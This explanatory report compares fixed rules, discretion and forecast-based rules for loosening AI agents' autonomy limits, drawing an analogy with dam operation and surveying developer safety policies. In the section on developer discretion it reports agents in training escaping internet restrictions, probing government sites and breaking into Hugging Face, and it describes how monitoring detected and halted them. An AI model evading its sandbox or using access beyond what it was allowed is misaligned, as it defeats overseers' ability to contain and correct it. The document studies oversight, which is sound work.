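# Fixed rules versus discretionary judgment for granting AI agents more autonomy

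## What does it mean to give an AI agent more autonomy, and why compare it with running a dam?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases. The people who deploy one normally restrict what it may do without a person's approval, and they must eventually decide whether to loosen those restrictions. They could decide in advance when to do so, leave the decision to the judgment of whoever is in charge, or tie the restrictions to a running estimate of how much risk the agent poses. Dam operators face a similar choice every winter about how full to let a reservoir get before the next storm, and engineers have spent years comparing the options.

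### The agent and its limits

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two AI companies. OpenAI's is based on independence (the system accomplishes tasks on the user's behalf), while Anthropic's is based on the model's control over its own process and tools. The definition above stays close to a simpler one in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act. The researchers chose this definition because they wanted something they could count in usage data. It has the advantage of not requiring autonomy, so a system that has to ask before every step still counts as an agent.

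A software company's coding agent might be able to read and edit the company's files, run code, access the internet and deploy new versions to customers. An autonomy limit restricts what the agent may do without a person's approval. The company can set one for each of these abilities, or for the money the agent spends and the hours it runs. It might let the agent read and edit files freely, run code only on a test machine, and go online or deploy only with an engineer's approval. Granting autonomy means loosening a limit, for instance by dropping the approval step for internet access, and withdrawing it means restoring that step.

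Mistakes with these abilities differ a good deal in their consequences. An engineer can undo a bad edit in a minute because the version-control system keeps the old file. A faulty deployment may leak customers' data before anyone notices, and rolling it back doesn't recover the data. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether a person must approve an action is a design choice, but whether anyone can undo it is a property of the action itself, so requiring approval for a deployment doesn't make it reversible. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic had its own model classify nearly a million actions by agents, and the model labeled 0.8% of them irreversible. Almost half of the actions it classified came from software engineering, though, where undoing things is unusually easy.

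Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries*, a training unit for developers, describes four stages of autonomy for this kind of agent. At first the agent can only propose changes. Later it can merge low-risk changes after automatic checks, then deploy to a staging site (a private copy of the product), and finally deploy to customers, still with human approval. Teams move to the next stage as the agent's behavior proves reliable. A policy on autonomy has to specify how reliable the agent must be, over what period, and who judges this.

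### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. They sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user. For the coding agent, the levels would look roughly like this:

1. Operator. The user plans the work and the agent helps on request, for instance by completing a line of code. It does nothing until the user invokes it or approves a suggestion.
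2. Collaborator. User and agent plan together and split the work. The user can edit the agent's part or take it over at any point.
3. Consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and comes to the user for expertise and preferences, such as which of two database designs to pick. The user can ask for changes but may have no way to take the controls.
4. Approver. The agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action like a deployment. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval.
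5. Observer. The agent does everything. The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, and that is all.

A mid-2025 assessment on the five-level autonomy scale put Microsoft Copilot at level 1, GitHub's coding agent at level 3 and Devin, another coding agent, at level 4. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to rate the risk of agents that companies build in-house. It traces the idea of such scales to an older one, with ten levels, that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea machines.

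Feng and colleagues mainly argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple task. To illustrate, they keep the model, tools and computer the same and show how the agent would handle one request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI, at each of the five levels. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) makes the same distinction between autonomy as an ability and autonomy as a right that somebody grants, and adds that an agent with less room to act may make worse decisions.

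Usage data fit the claim. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Both groups had the same product. (Some of the rise may just be people getting around to changing a default setting that makes them approve every action.)

It is easier to separate autonomy from capability by lowering autonomy than by raising it. A company can always make a strong agent ask permission, but assigning a weak agent to level 5 won't make it reliable. The test that Feng and colleagues propose also blurs the distinction somewhat. Evaluators would run the agent without help, then add user involvement step by step until it passes. An agent might need help because its design makes it ask or because it is bad at the task, and it would get the same level either way.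 Still, the basic distinction seems right, and the policy question depends on it, because nobody would need to decide how much autonomy to grant an agent if its capability already determined that.

Feng and colleagues use "autonomy" for how little the user is involved, and "agency" for the capacity to act intentionally, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator has a lot of autonomy but little agency. An autonomy limit in the sense above covers both, since a company worried about an agent using the internet can either remove that tool or require a person to approve its use.

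### Three ways to decide

Suppose the coding agent currently needs approval for every deployment, and the company wonders when to drop the requirement for small changes.

With a fixed rule, the company sets the limit in advance, by date or by threshold. A date such as March 1 arrives whether or not the agent has done well. A threshold, such as 500 approved deployments in a row without a rollback (the numbers are invented), makes the company wait for evidence, and the agent may never reach it. But that evidence is about the past. Once the agent has passed 500, the rule makes no allowance for engineers rebuilding the payment system this week, when everything is more fragile than usual. Both kinds of rule count as fixed because neither changes with current estimates of risk.

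With discretion, the person in charge decides case by case. The head of engineering might let the agent deploy alone on Tuesday and stop it on Thursday, for reasons that weren't written down beforehand.

A forecast-informed rule is a procedure, agreed in advance, for adjusting the limit as a live risk estimate changes. Each morning the company might estimate the probability that an unapproved deployment causes a serious outage that day, and waive approval only while the estimate is below one in a thousand. That figure is the risk tolerance, the highest probability of a bad outcome that the policy allows. An outsider can check whether the company followed the formula, because it stays the same even though the limit may change daily.

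A company can combine these. It can add a ceiling, a limit that neither a forecast nor the person in charge may exceed. For example, the agent might never be allowed to access customers' payment records on its own. The company can also allow an override, which lets the person in charge depart from what the rule or formula prescribes.

### The dam operator's problem

A reservoir built for both water supply and flood control has one volume and two uses for it. People drink the stored water and irrigate with it. Empty space catches a flood before it reaches the towns downstream. The same acre-foot can't do both jobs at once. (An acre-foot, the American unit for reservoirs, covers an acre to a depth of one foot, or about 1,230 cubic meters.)

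Lake Mendocino in northern California holds 116,500 acre-feet before water reaches the spillway. For decades the US Army Corps of Engineers, which owns the dam, ran it by a rule curve, also called a guide curve, which sets the highest water level allowed on each date except during floods. *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) gives the limit as 68,400 acre-feet from November through February. It began to rise on March 1, reached 111,000 on May 10, and started back down on October 1. Operators kept the space between the limit and the spillway empty to catch floods. This flood space was 48,100 acre-feet in midwinter and only 5,500 in summer.

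The water supply and the floods come in the same season. The watershed gets 93% of its precipitation between October and May, a large share of it in three or four big storms, so operators had to keep the lake low during the months when they could have filled it. After a storm pushed the lake above the curve, they released the extra water as fast as was feasible to make room for the next storm, without using forecasts. In UC San Diego's *New Forecast-Informed Decision-Making Tool Implemented at Northern California Reservoir*, Nick Malasavage of the Corps recalled having to make room "regardless of the upcoming weather."

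A rule curve is a fixed rule based on dates. Engineers derive its levels from statistics on past rainstorms, according to GAO's *Additional Steps Needed for Review and Revision of Water Control Manuals* (2016), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. Lake Mendocino's operators also had a threshold to follow. They limited releases to keep the river at Hopland, a flood-prone town downstream, below 8,000 cubic feet per second as far as possible. There was also some room for discretion. GAO describes temporary deviations, in which a local Corps office asks to depart from the plan, for example during a drought, and a division commander decides.

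Operators could also look ahead, keeping the water if the coming week is dry and lowering the lake before a big storm. For this they need the probability that the lake will overflow, which they can estimate from an ensemble forecast. Forecasters run a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, which gives them a set of equally plausible forecasts, and count the outcomes. Lake Mendocino's researchers worked with sets of 61. If 6 of the 61 show the lake overflowing, the estimated probability is about 10%. As the Met Office's *What is an ensemble forecast?* points out, the method assumes that the model is perfect, so a flaw common to all 61 runs won't show up as disagreement among them.

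They also need enough lead time, which is how far in advance forecasters predict an event. A lake takes days to lower safely, because releasing water too fast floods the people the dam is meant to protect. Jasperse and colleagues found that lead times of one to five days were the most critical at Lake Mendocino. Forecast skill, meaning how much better a forecast is than a simple baseline such as the historical average, generally shrinks as lead time grows. An operator therefore needs to know whether enough skill remains at the lead time their dam requires. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, a guide to screening other dams, assesses this site by site.

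The Corps has moved toward forecasts cautiously. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Talbot and Yeates, 2026) quotes a sentence the Corps added to its regulations in 2016, which lets operators use forecasts for planning but says releases should follow observed conditions "to the extent practicable." Lake Mendocino's manual has gone further since October 2025. It lets operators keep up to 11,650 acre-feet of extra water in the flood space, about a quarter of the old winter flood space, at the Corps's discretion, when forecasts and decision tools indicate that it is safe. The arrangement combines forecasts and human judgment with a limit on how much extra water operators can keep.

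### Lining up the two cases

| At the dam | With an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Rule curve | Autonomy limit set by a fixed rule |
| Water held above the curve | Extra autonomy granted |
| Empty flood space | Safety margin: things the agent could do but may not do without approval |
| Ensemble forecast | Live estimate of the agent's risk |
| Lowering the lake before a storm | Withdrawing autonomy before a risky period |

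An approval step slows the company down every ordinary day and helps on the rare day when an engineer catches a problem. Similarly, keeping space empty behind a dam for floods means storing less water through every dry week, but it helps when a storm comes. The company can't have both the speed and the check on the same deployment, because nobody first reviews a deployment that the agent can make without asking.

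The word "release" can be misleading in this comparison, because the water held back corresponds to autonomy. Releasing water before a storm makes room in the lake and lowers the risk of a flood, while "releasing" an agent, in the ordinary sense of letting it loose, raises the risk. It is safest to use "release" only for water and to speak of granting and withdrawing autonomy.

The comparison is inexact. A lake's level is a single number, but the coding agent has at least five limits, and there is no obvious way to weigh internet access against another hour of running time. An engineer can revoke a permission in seconds, so an agent's overseers might need far less warning than a dam's, provided that people are free to take over the approvals. An agent may also change its behavior in response to predictions about it, whereas a storm doesn't.

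*Assured autonomy* (2025) already compares the rules for autonomous AI systems to those of a power grid. Grid engineers once used calculations to recommend adjustments, which human operators carried out. Now that more of the control is automatic, engineers increasingly write the limits that the controllers must satisfy, including requirements to hold capacity in reserve. Reserve capacity is similar to a reservoir's flood space. Dams add a record of people raising and lowering such a limit as the forecast changes, with results that others could measure.

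However, the researchers measured stored water and flood damage, not anything about AI. Jasperse and colleagues restrict their conclusions to Lake Mendocino because every watershed is different. Their findings don't automatically hold for another reservoir, let alone for a coding agent. Applying them to agents is an argument by analogy, and the forecast is probably its weakest part. Meteorologists can check their predictions against decades of storms, but it's far from clear that anyone can estimate an agent's risk nearly as well.

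## How are the limits on AI agents set today?

Model developers, the businesses that build agents, and the people who use them all set limits on AI agents. The developer decides whether to train a model, when its own staff may use it and when to sell it. A business that builds an agent on the model chooses its tools and approval steps, and the person working with the agent decides how closely to watch it. Developers have explained their decisions in the most detail. Those decisions usually cover everything a model does, so they are less precise than separate limits on a coding agent's internet access or deployments. They still involve choosing who loosens a limit and on what grounds, and developers use all three ways of deciding, though the adaptive kind is rare.

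### Waiting periods

Anthropic has adopted a fixed rule based on time. On November 30, 2026, its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model (one of its most advanced) to help build its successors. The rule responds to concern about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models helps build a better one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei thinks that waiting periods would "prevent it from accelerating out of control" and that even a short one keeps a new model from starting on the next generation immediately.

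A waiting period also avoids the need to decide how much help from AI is too much. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", and points out that companies have for years used models for mundane improvements, such as writing code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model builds its successor with no human involved. Use of AI becomes dangerous somewhere between the two, and it's hard to say where. A waiting period still requires people to decide which work counts as improving future models, and which models are new enough to require a wait.

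The length of the waiting period looks fairly arbitrary. Nobody has a record of runaway self-improvement to base it on, the way engineers could base a dam's rule curve on statistics from past storms. For legislation, Amodei suggests an initial 60 to 90 days and would let a government agency lengthen the wait. Anthropic's own waiting period is less than a quarter as long, though Amodei says the company may extend it. The Straits Times connects the gap to pressure from investors.

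The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has at least tried to estimate what the wait would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate how much it would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. All these figures are forecasts, taken from the medians of wide distributions, so they are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

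Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reports the company's explanation that it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay has a fixed minimum length, but when it ends is at Anthropic's discretion, because Amodei says the company will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

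Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since other research continues in the meantime, but thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. The work staff did during the delay may matter more. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used the time to assign more people to security work, and that it repaired more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others.

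Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that if that were true, somebody inside would probably blow the whistle after such a public statement. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who would be better able to check.

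### Capability thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks, their published policies on dangerous capabilities, rely on capability thresholds instead of dates. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI was still using these categories in August 2026, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

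Under these thresholds, the developer adds restrictions when a model becomes more capable, however well it has behaved so far. The agent in the coding example, by contrast, earned autonomy through 500 successful deployments. Restricting models by capability seems sensible for hacking or weapons, where a single failure could do enormous damage and a clean record offers limited reassurance.

They also leave a lot to judgment. Somebody has to decide whether preliminary evidence is enough to say that Astra has crossed the threshold. If it has, OpenAI must then decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

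Anthropic (2026) calls its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework. The first version, in September 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3, in February 2026, no longer made that promise unconditionally. Three more versions took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

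Anthropic says it revises the policy because governing risk in a fast-moving field should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". A threshold written in 2023 could easily be wrong for a model from 2026, and the company publishes each revision with the changes marked. But a rule constrains its author much less if the author can issue three new versions in ten weeks. By contrast, the local office at a dam run by the Army Corps of Engineers has to ask a division commander even for a temporary departure from the plan.

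Thresholds for individual models also don't limit how fast new models arrive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a separate policy on this, because measures against deploying dangerous models may not be enough without it. Lifland would go further and cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. This cap would also be a fixed rule, but people could apply it without first agreeing on how dangerous a particular model is.

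### The developer's discretion

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is a clear case of discretion. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case, the argument that the training was safe enough, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

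The first assumption turned out to be false. The second one held up better. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system detected the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. Staff took another two and a half hours or so to stop the run. (OpenAI has since built a much faster way to halt its research jobs.)

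Before resuming training, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes a looser version, that training would resume "only when we are confident" in the additional safeguards. Neither version included a date or a pass mark. The pause ended on October 1, after OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking.

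It's hard to see how a fixed rule could have done the same job. A rule could have required stopping any agent found on the internet, but OpenAI also halted work on models that hadn't done anything wrong, because they depended on controls it no longer trusted. The weakness of relying on judgment is that the people in charge must be willing to accept the disruption. OpenAI has been willing more than once. In August it disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest model, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It told reporters in September that it expected to "hit pause" again, but neither that statement nor its past halts oblige it to.

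Safety cases are partly an attempt to make such decisions less personal. A safety case, already used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the pause ended, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as aviation's because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

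The September incident suggests that even a rough safety case can help people diagnose a failure. OpenAI had written down an assumption, so when the agent reached the internet, staff could see which part of the argument had failed and which other training runs relied on it. It's less clear that a safety case helps people decide when to grant autonomy, because someone still has to judge whether the argument is good enough, and the people best placed to do that mostly work for the company that wants to proceed.

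OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, applies this kind of review to three stages in the life of a model. A model has to pass a safety review, which covers both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 gives the details:

- **Research.** Staff train and test the model in an isolated environment. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment (getting the model to behave as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm on its own.
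- **Staff use.** Employees use the model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Beforehand it tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, for example, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model tends to behave.
- **Release.** Customers get access. OpenAI runs more tests first, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and goes back over the alerts that its monitoring raised during staff use.

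The strictest containment therefore applies to models that no customer has used yet. OpenAI gives three reasons. These models haven't finished their safety training or reviews. Researchers sometimes run them on a much larger scale than customers do, as when 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A training run also involves a vast number of actions that no person reviews individually.

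OpenAI's stages resemble the four in Microsoft's training unit for developers, where a coding agent progresses from proposing changes to deploying them. OpenAI is more specific about what happens at each stage, and it uses evidence from one stage in the review for the next. It says it will stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short of its standard, but its own people must judge whether it does. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and the board's committee oversees them.

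Anthropic makes similar decisions. Its August risk report describes a review before internal deployment, and The Straits Times reports that the company has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures can keep up.

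### The user's discretion

Once customers are using an agent, much of the discretion over its autonomy passes to them. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that experienced users switched on full automatic approval about twice as often as new ones. The study also measured how often people interrupted the agent and how long each turn lasted. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, has a question or is interrupted by the user.

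Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. The most likely explanation is that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent run while they watch for trouble and stepping in when they see it. Users who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, because they can simply refuse the next one.

The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggested that a rapid influx of new users might have changed the mix of sessions, and that people may have returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

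The data cover how people supervised the agent but not the accidents that followed, so we can't tell from them whether sessions with automatic approval went wrong more often, or whether users were right to loosen their limits. Users who had a bad experience may have quit long before their 750th session, which would leave mostly trusting users in the most experienced group. A 45-minute turn may involve a harder task or just a slower one, and neither is necessarily more dangerous. Manual approval is also hard to use as a comparison, because a user who clicks "approve" 50 times in an hour may not be reading what they approve.

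Anthropic nevertheless argues against requiring a person to approve every action, saying this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. It prefers to ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. This is a reasonable case for leaving the choice to users, although Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in making it. The rise in interruptions gives the case some support, but it would be stronger with evidence that the interruptions come in time.

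### Limits that adapt

The Singapore Consensus, a joint statement on AI safety research that first appeared in 2025, makes the clearest recommendation for adaptive limits. Its 2026 version advises overseers to relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates good performance, instead of setting its level of autonomy permanently. Adaptive limits are appealing because people know least about an agent when it launches.

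Only some versions of this practice are forecast-informed rules. If a company drops an approval step after 500 good deployments and never reviews that decision, it has applied a fixed threshold to the agent's past record. The limit is fully adaptive only if the company keeps adjusting it to a current estimate of risk, which includes withdrawing autonomy when the estimate gets worse.

OpenAI already has something closer to a live estimate of risk for individual actions. Employees who use Codex, its coding agent, must generally run it with Auto-Review, a feature that assesses the agent's actions and sends potentially dangerous ones back to the user. Whether an action needs approval therefore depends on its estimated risk, under a procedure that OpenAI chose in advance. Auto-Review assesses only the current action, whereas a dam operator's forecast covers the coming days and allows the operator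 to lower the lake before a storm arrives. Auto-Review wouldn't help the company foresee that next week is a bad time to let the agent deploy alone.

OpenAI has also proposed adaptive limits for the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a company post that calls for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would move as confidence in safety improves and as people's capabilities grow. At each new threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before continuing, starting with how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI wants shared rules because a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, which it says was an effect of its own pause.

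The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass the check. One suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text and which OpenAI would use alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. But perplexity measures capability, and a policy that loosens limits as safety improves also needs a measure of safety. "Confidence" can't be that measure until somebody specifies how to estimate it and how much is enough.

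### What the law requires

Two laws that bear on these practices leave the choice of method largely open. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives the companies' own thresholds some legal force. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

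Under the European Union's AI Act, human oversight of high-risk systems should be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A company could try to meet that standard with a fixed approval rule, a supervisor's judgment or a risk formula. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under the Act. The company's separate *Preparedness Framework* sets out its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond the law. The legal framework relies partly on compute thresholds, which are fixed rules based on the amount of computation used to train a model. These thresholds help determine which models the law covers, but they don't limit what an agent may do without approval.

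Amodei wants legislation that would go further. His proposal would make the waiting period a legal minimum that an agency could lengthen but not shorten, combining a fixed rule with limited discretion. The government could also block a model's release, or even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a well-defined process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

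Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that any process can remove the contested judgments, given the current state of risk assessment. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a good process can make decisions less secretive even if they still depend on judgment. Lifland would still rather have the government make these decisions than rely on companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

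## When does following a fixed rule cause harm?

Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period only in November 2026, so it's too early to know how well it works. Dam operators have followed fixed rules for decades, and some of the failures are well documented. At Lake Mendocino in 2012, operators released water that the region badly needed a few months later. At Nomura Dam in Japan in 2018, operators had a rule designed for smaller storms and ran out of flood space in a record one. Five people died downstream. In both places the operators seem to have followed the rule correctly.

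### How engineers draw a rule curve

Engineers use records of past floods to set a dam's rule curve, which limits how high the lake can be at each time of year. For each part of the year, they estimate how much water a severe flood would bring into the lake and how much the dam could safely release during it. The lake has to hold the difference. As an invented example, suppose a January flood would bring 60,000 acre-feet in four days, and the river downstream could take 5,000 acre-feet a day from the dam. Operators would need 40,000 acre-feet of empty space when the storm arrives, so the January limit would be far enough below the spillway to leave that much room. The same calculation gives a higher limit for a dry season.

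The Army Corps of Engineers published Lake Mendocino's curve in 1959, based on less than twenty years of streamflow records going back to 1940, according to the FIRO Steering Committee's *Preliminary Viability Assessment of Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (2017). The Corps used the flood of January 1943 as its benchmark for a severe flood, and later the flood of December 1955, even though the storm of December 1964 produced a higher flow and was the first to send water over the spillway.

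Curves like this are cautious by design. Engineers set the level for each day in January long before anyone knows the weather, so they have to leave room for a severe flood every day, even though most Januaries don't have one. Delaney, Mendoza and colleagues call the curves "typically conservative for flood protection" in *Ensemble Flow Forecasts for Risk Based Reservoir Operations of Lake Mendocino*. This caution can reduce the water left for other uses.

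Before forecasts were reliable, operators had little alternative to a fixed rule. Floods on the Russian River develop within 24 to 48 hours of the start of a storm. Releasing 10,000 acre-feet from Lake Mendocino takes about two days if operators keep the river within its target flow. If they had waited for rain before making room in the lake, they would have been too late.

### Water lost at Lake Mendocino

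Delaney and colleagues compare water years 2012 and 2013 at Lake Mendocino. A water year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named after the year in which it ends. Total rainfall was about the same in both years, but the rain came at different times, so the lake had enough water in 2012 and a shortage in 2013.

Lake levels from the Corps show how the two years diverged. Malasavage and Lozoff (2023), in *Pool Operations and Application of Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO) in 2023*, list the height of the lake's surface on the same dates each year:

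| Date | Water year 2012 (feet) | Water year 2013 (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| November 25 | 736.1 | 729.3 |
| December 25 | 732.0 | 749.9 |
| April 12 | 748.7 | 734.3 |
| July 4 | 748.3 | 730.1 |
| September 1 | 741.4 | 721.9 |

In water year 2012 the lake was low at Christmas and almost 17 feet higher by mid-April. The curve rises from March 1, so operators could keep much of the water that came in spring. In water year 2013 the lake rose by more than 20 feet between late November and Christmas, when the curve was at its lowest.

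Most of that rise came from an atmospheric river, a long, narrow band of moist air that can bring a large part of California's annual rain in a few days. It filled roughly half the space that operators were supposed to keep empty for floods, adding about 25,000 acre-feet of water. Forecasters expected no storms or flooding soon, but the operators "played it by the book" and released the water, according to Petaluma360's *Lake Mendocino gets more water under new dam operating rules*.

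Little rain fell after that, and calendar year 2013 was the driest on record, although rainfall for the water year was normal because much of it had come before January. The curve rose as usual in spring, but there was little water to fill the extra space. The Sonoma County Water Agency asked state regulators for permission to reduce the required river flows for fish because it feared the lake would drop to an unsafe level by autumn. A year after the storm, the lake held only about 25,000 acre-feet, the same amount that operators had released from the flood space. It remained low through 2014.

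The curve was only one cause. Lake Mendocino also depends on water that a power company diverts from the neighboring Eel River, and these imports had fallen from about 160,000 acre-feet a year to an average of 72,000 since 2006. The committee says the lake dropped by more than 35% after the storm. That figure seems to include other water too, since the 25,000 acre-feet of flood-space water was only about 27% of what the lake held at its peak. The committee says only that keeping the water would have delayed and reduced the drought's effects.

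Hindsight is also a risk in judging this case, because nobody in December 2012 had a reliable forecast of a year-long drought. The operators could see several dry days ahead, which was a reason to keep the water that day and decide again the next. But releasing all 25,000 acre-feet, at 10,000 every two days, would have taken about five days, and the last of it would have needed two or three more to pass Guerneville, a flood-prone town downstream. Forecasts of big storms were not reliable that far ahead, so a careful operator might have kept only part of the water, perhaps the 11,650 acre-feet that the manual now allows. That would still have been useful in 2013, when an acre-foot could supply a household of four for a year.

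Operators can ask for a temporary deviation from the manual. Under guidance the Corps issued in 2014, a minor deviation may change storage by at most 5% of the lake's capacity, or about 5,800 acre-feet at Lake Mendocino, normally for no more than ten days. Anything larger is a major deviation and requires a risk analysis, which is hard to do in the week after a storm.

### The flood below Nomura Dam

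Nomura Dam is on the Hiji River, on the Japanese island of Shikoku, and Kanogawa Dam is about 20 kilometers downstream. The rule at issue here determines how operators handle a flood as it comes in, which a rule curve does not.

*Challenges in Flood Control Operation and Dissemination of Related Information* (Sumi, Mitsunari and Hamaguchi, 2021) describes how this rule changed. The original version was designed for a flood peaking at 1,300 cubic meters per second. Operators began holding back water when inflow reached 500, then gradually raised outflow to as much as 1,000. After a severe flood in July 1995, the authorities lowered the starting point to 300 because they hadn't finished improving the river channel downstream and wanted better protection against small and medium floods.

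The new rule, in force from 1996, does help in those floods. If inflow peaks at 450, operators following the old rule would let all of it through, while under the new one they start holding water back at 300. In a very large flood, however, the same head start becomes a problem:

1. Inflow passes 300, and operators start to store part of it. Under the old rule, they would still have all their flood space when inflow reached 500.
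2. Inflow keeps rising. Suppose it stays at 800 for several hours while outflow is 300. The lake then gains 500 cubic meters every second, or 1.8 million an hour, and 6 million cubic meters of flood space lasts three hours and 20 minutes. With outflow at 500, it would last about five and a half hours. (The inflow is invented and the real rules are less simple.)
3. The lake is nearly full, but the peak of the flood may still be to come. To protect the dam itself, operators open the gates until outflow matches inflow. From then on the dam no longer reduces the flood.
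4. Downstream, the river has been fairly low for hours. It now rises much faster than it would have done without a dam, and people have less time to notice and leave.

In July 2018 the catchment above Nomura received 419 mm of rain in 48 hours, compared with the 340 mm assumed in the flood control plan. Inflow peaked at a record 1,942 cubic meters per second, about 50% more than the original rule was designed for. The flood below the dam killed five people and inundated 650 houses. Jiji Press' *Locals Lose Suit over Dam Discharges in Western Japan Rain Disaster* reports eight deaths along the river after emergency releases from both dams.

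The operators at Nomura used the forecast to decide how much flood space to make. They lowered the lake before the main flood, which gave them 6.0 million cubic meters of space instead of the usual 3.5 million. But a fixed threshold still determined when they started filling it.

Late warnings also caused some of the harm. At 3:37 on the morning of July 7, the operators recognized that they would have to begin an emergency release at about 6:20, raising outflow to match inflow, and they told the town office. The mayor didn't issue an evacuation order until 5:18, which left residents about an hour before the release began. Flooding probably started 20 minutes after that.

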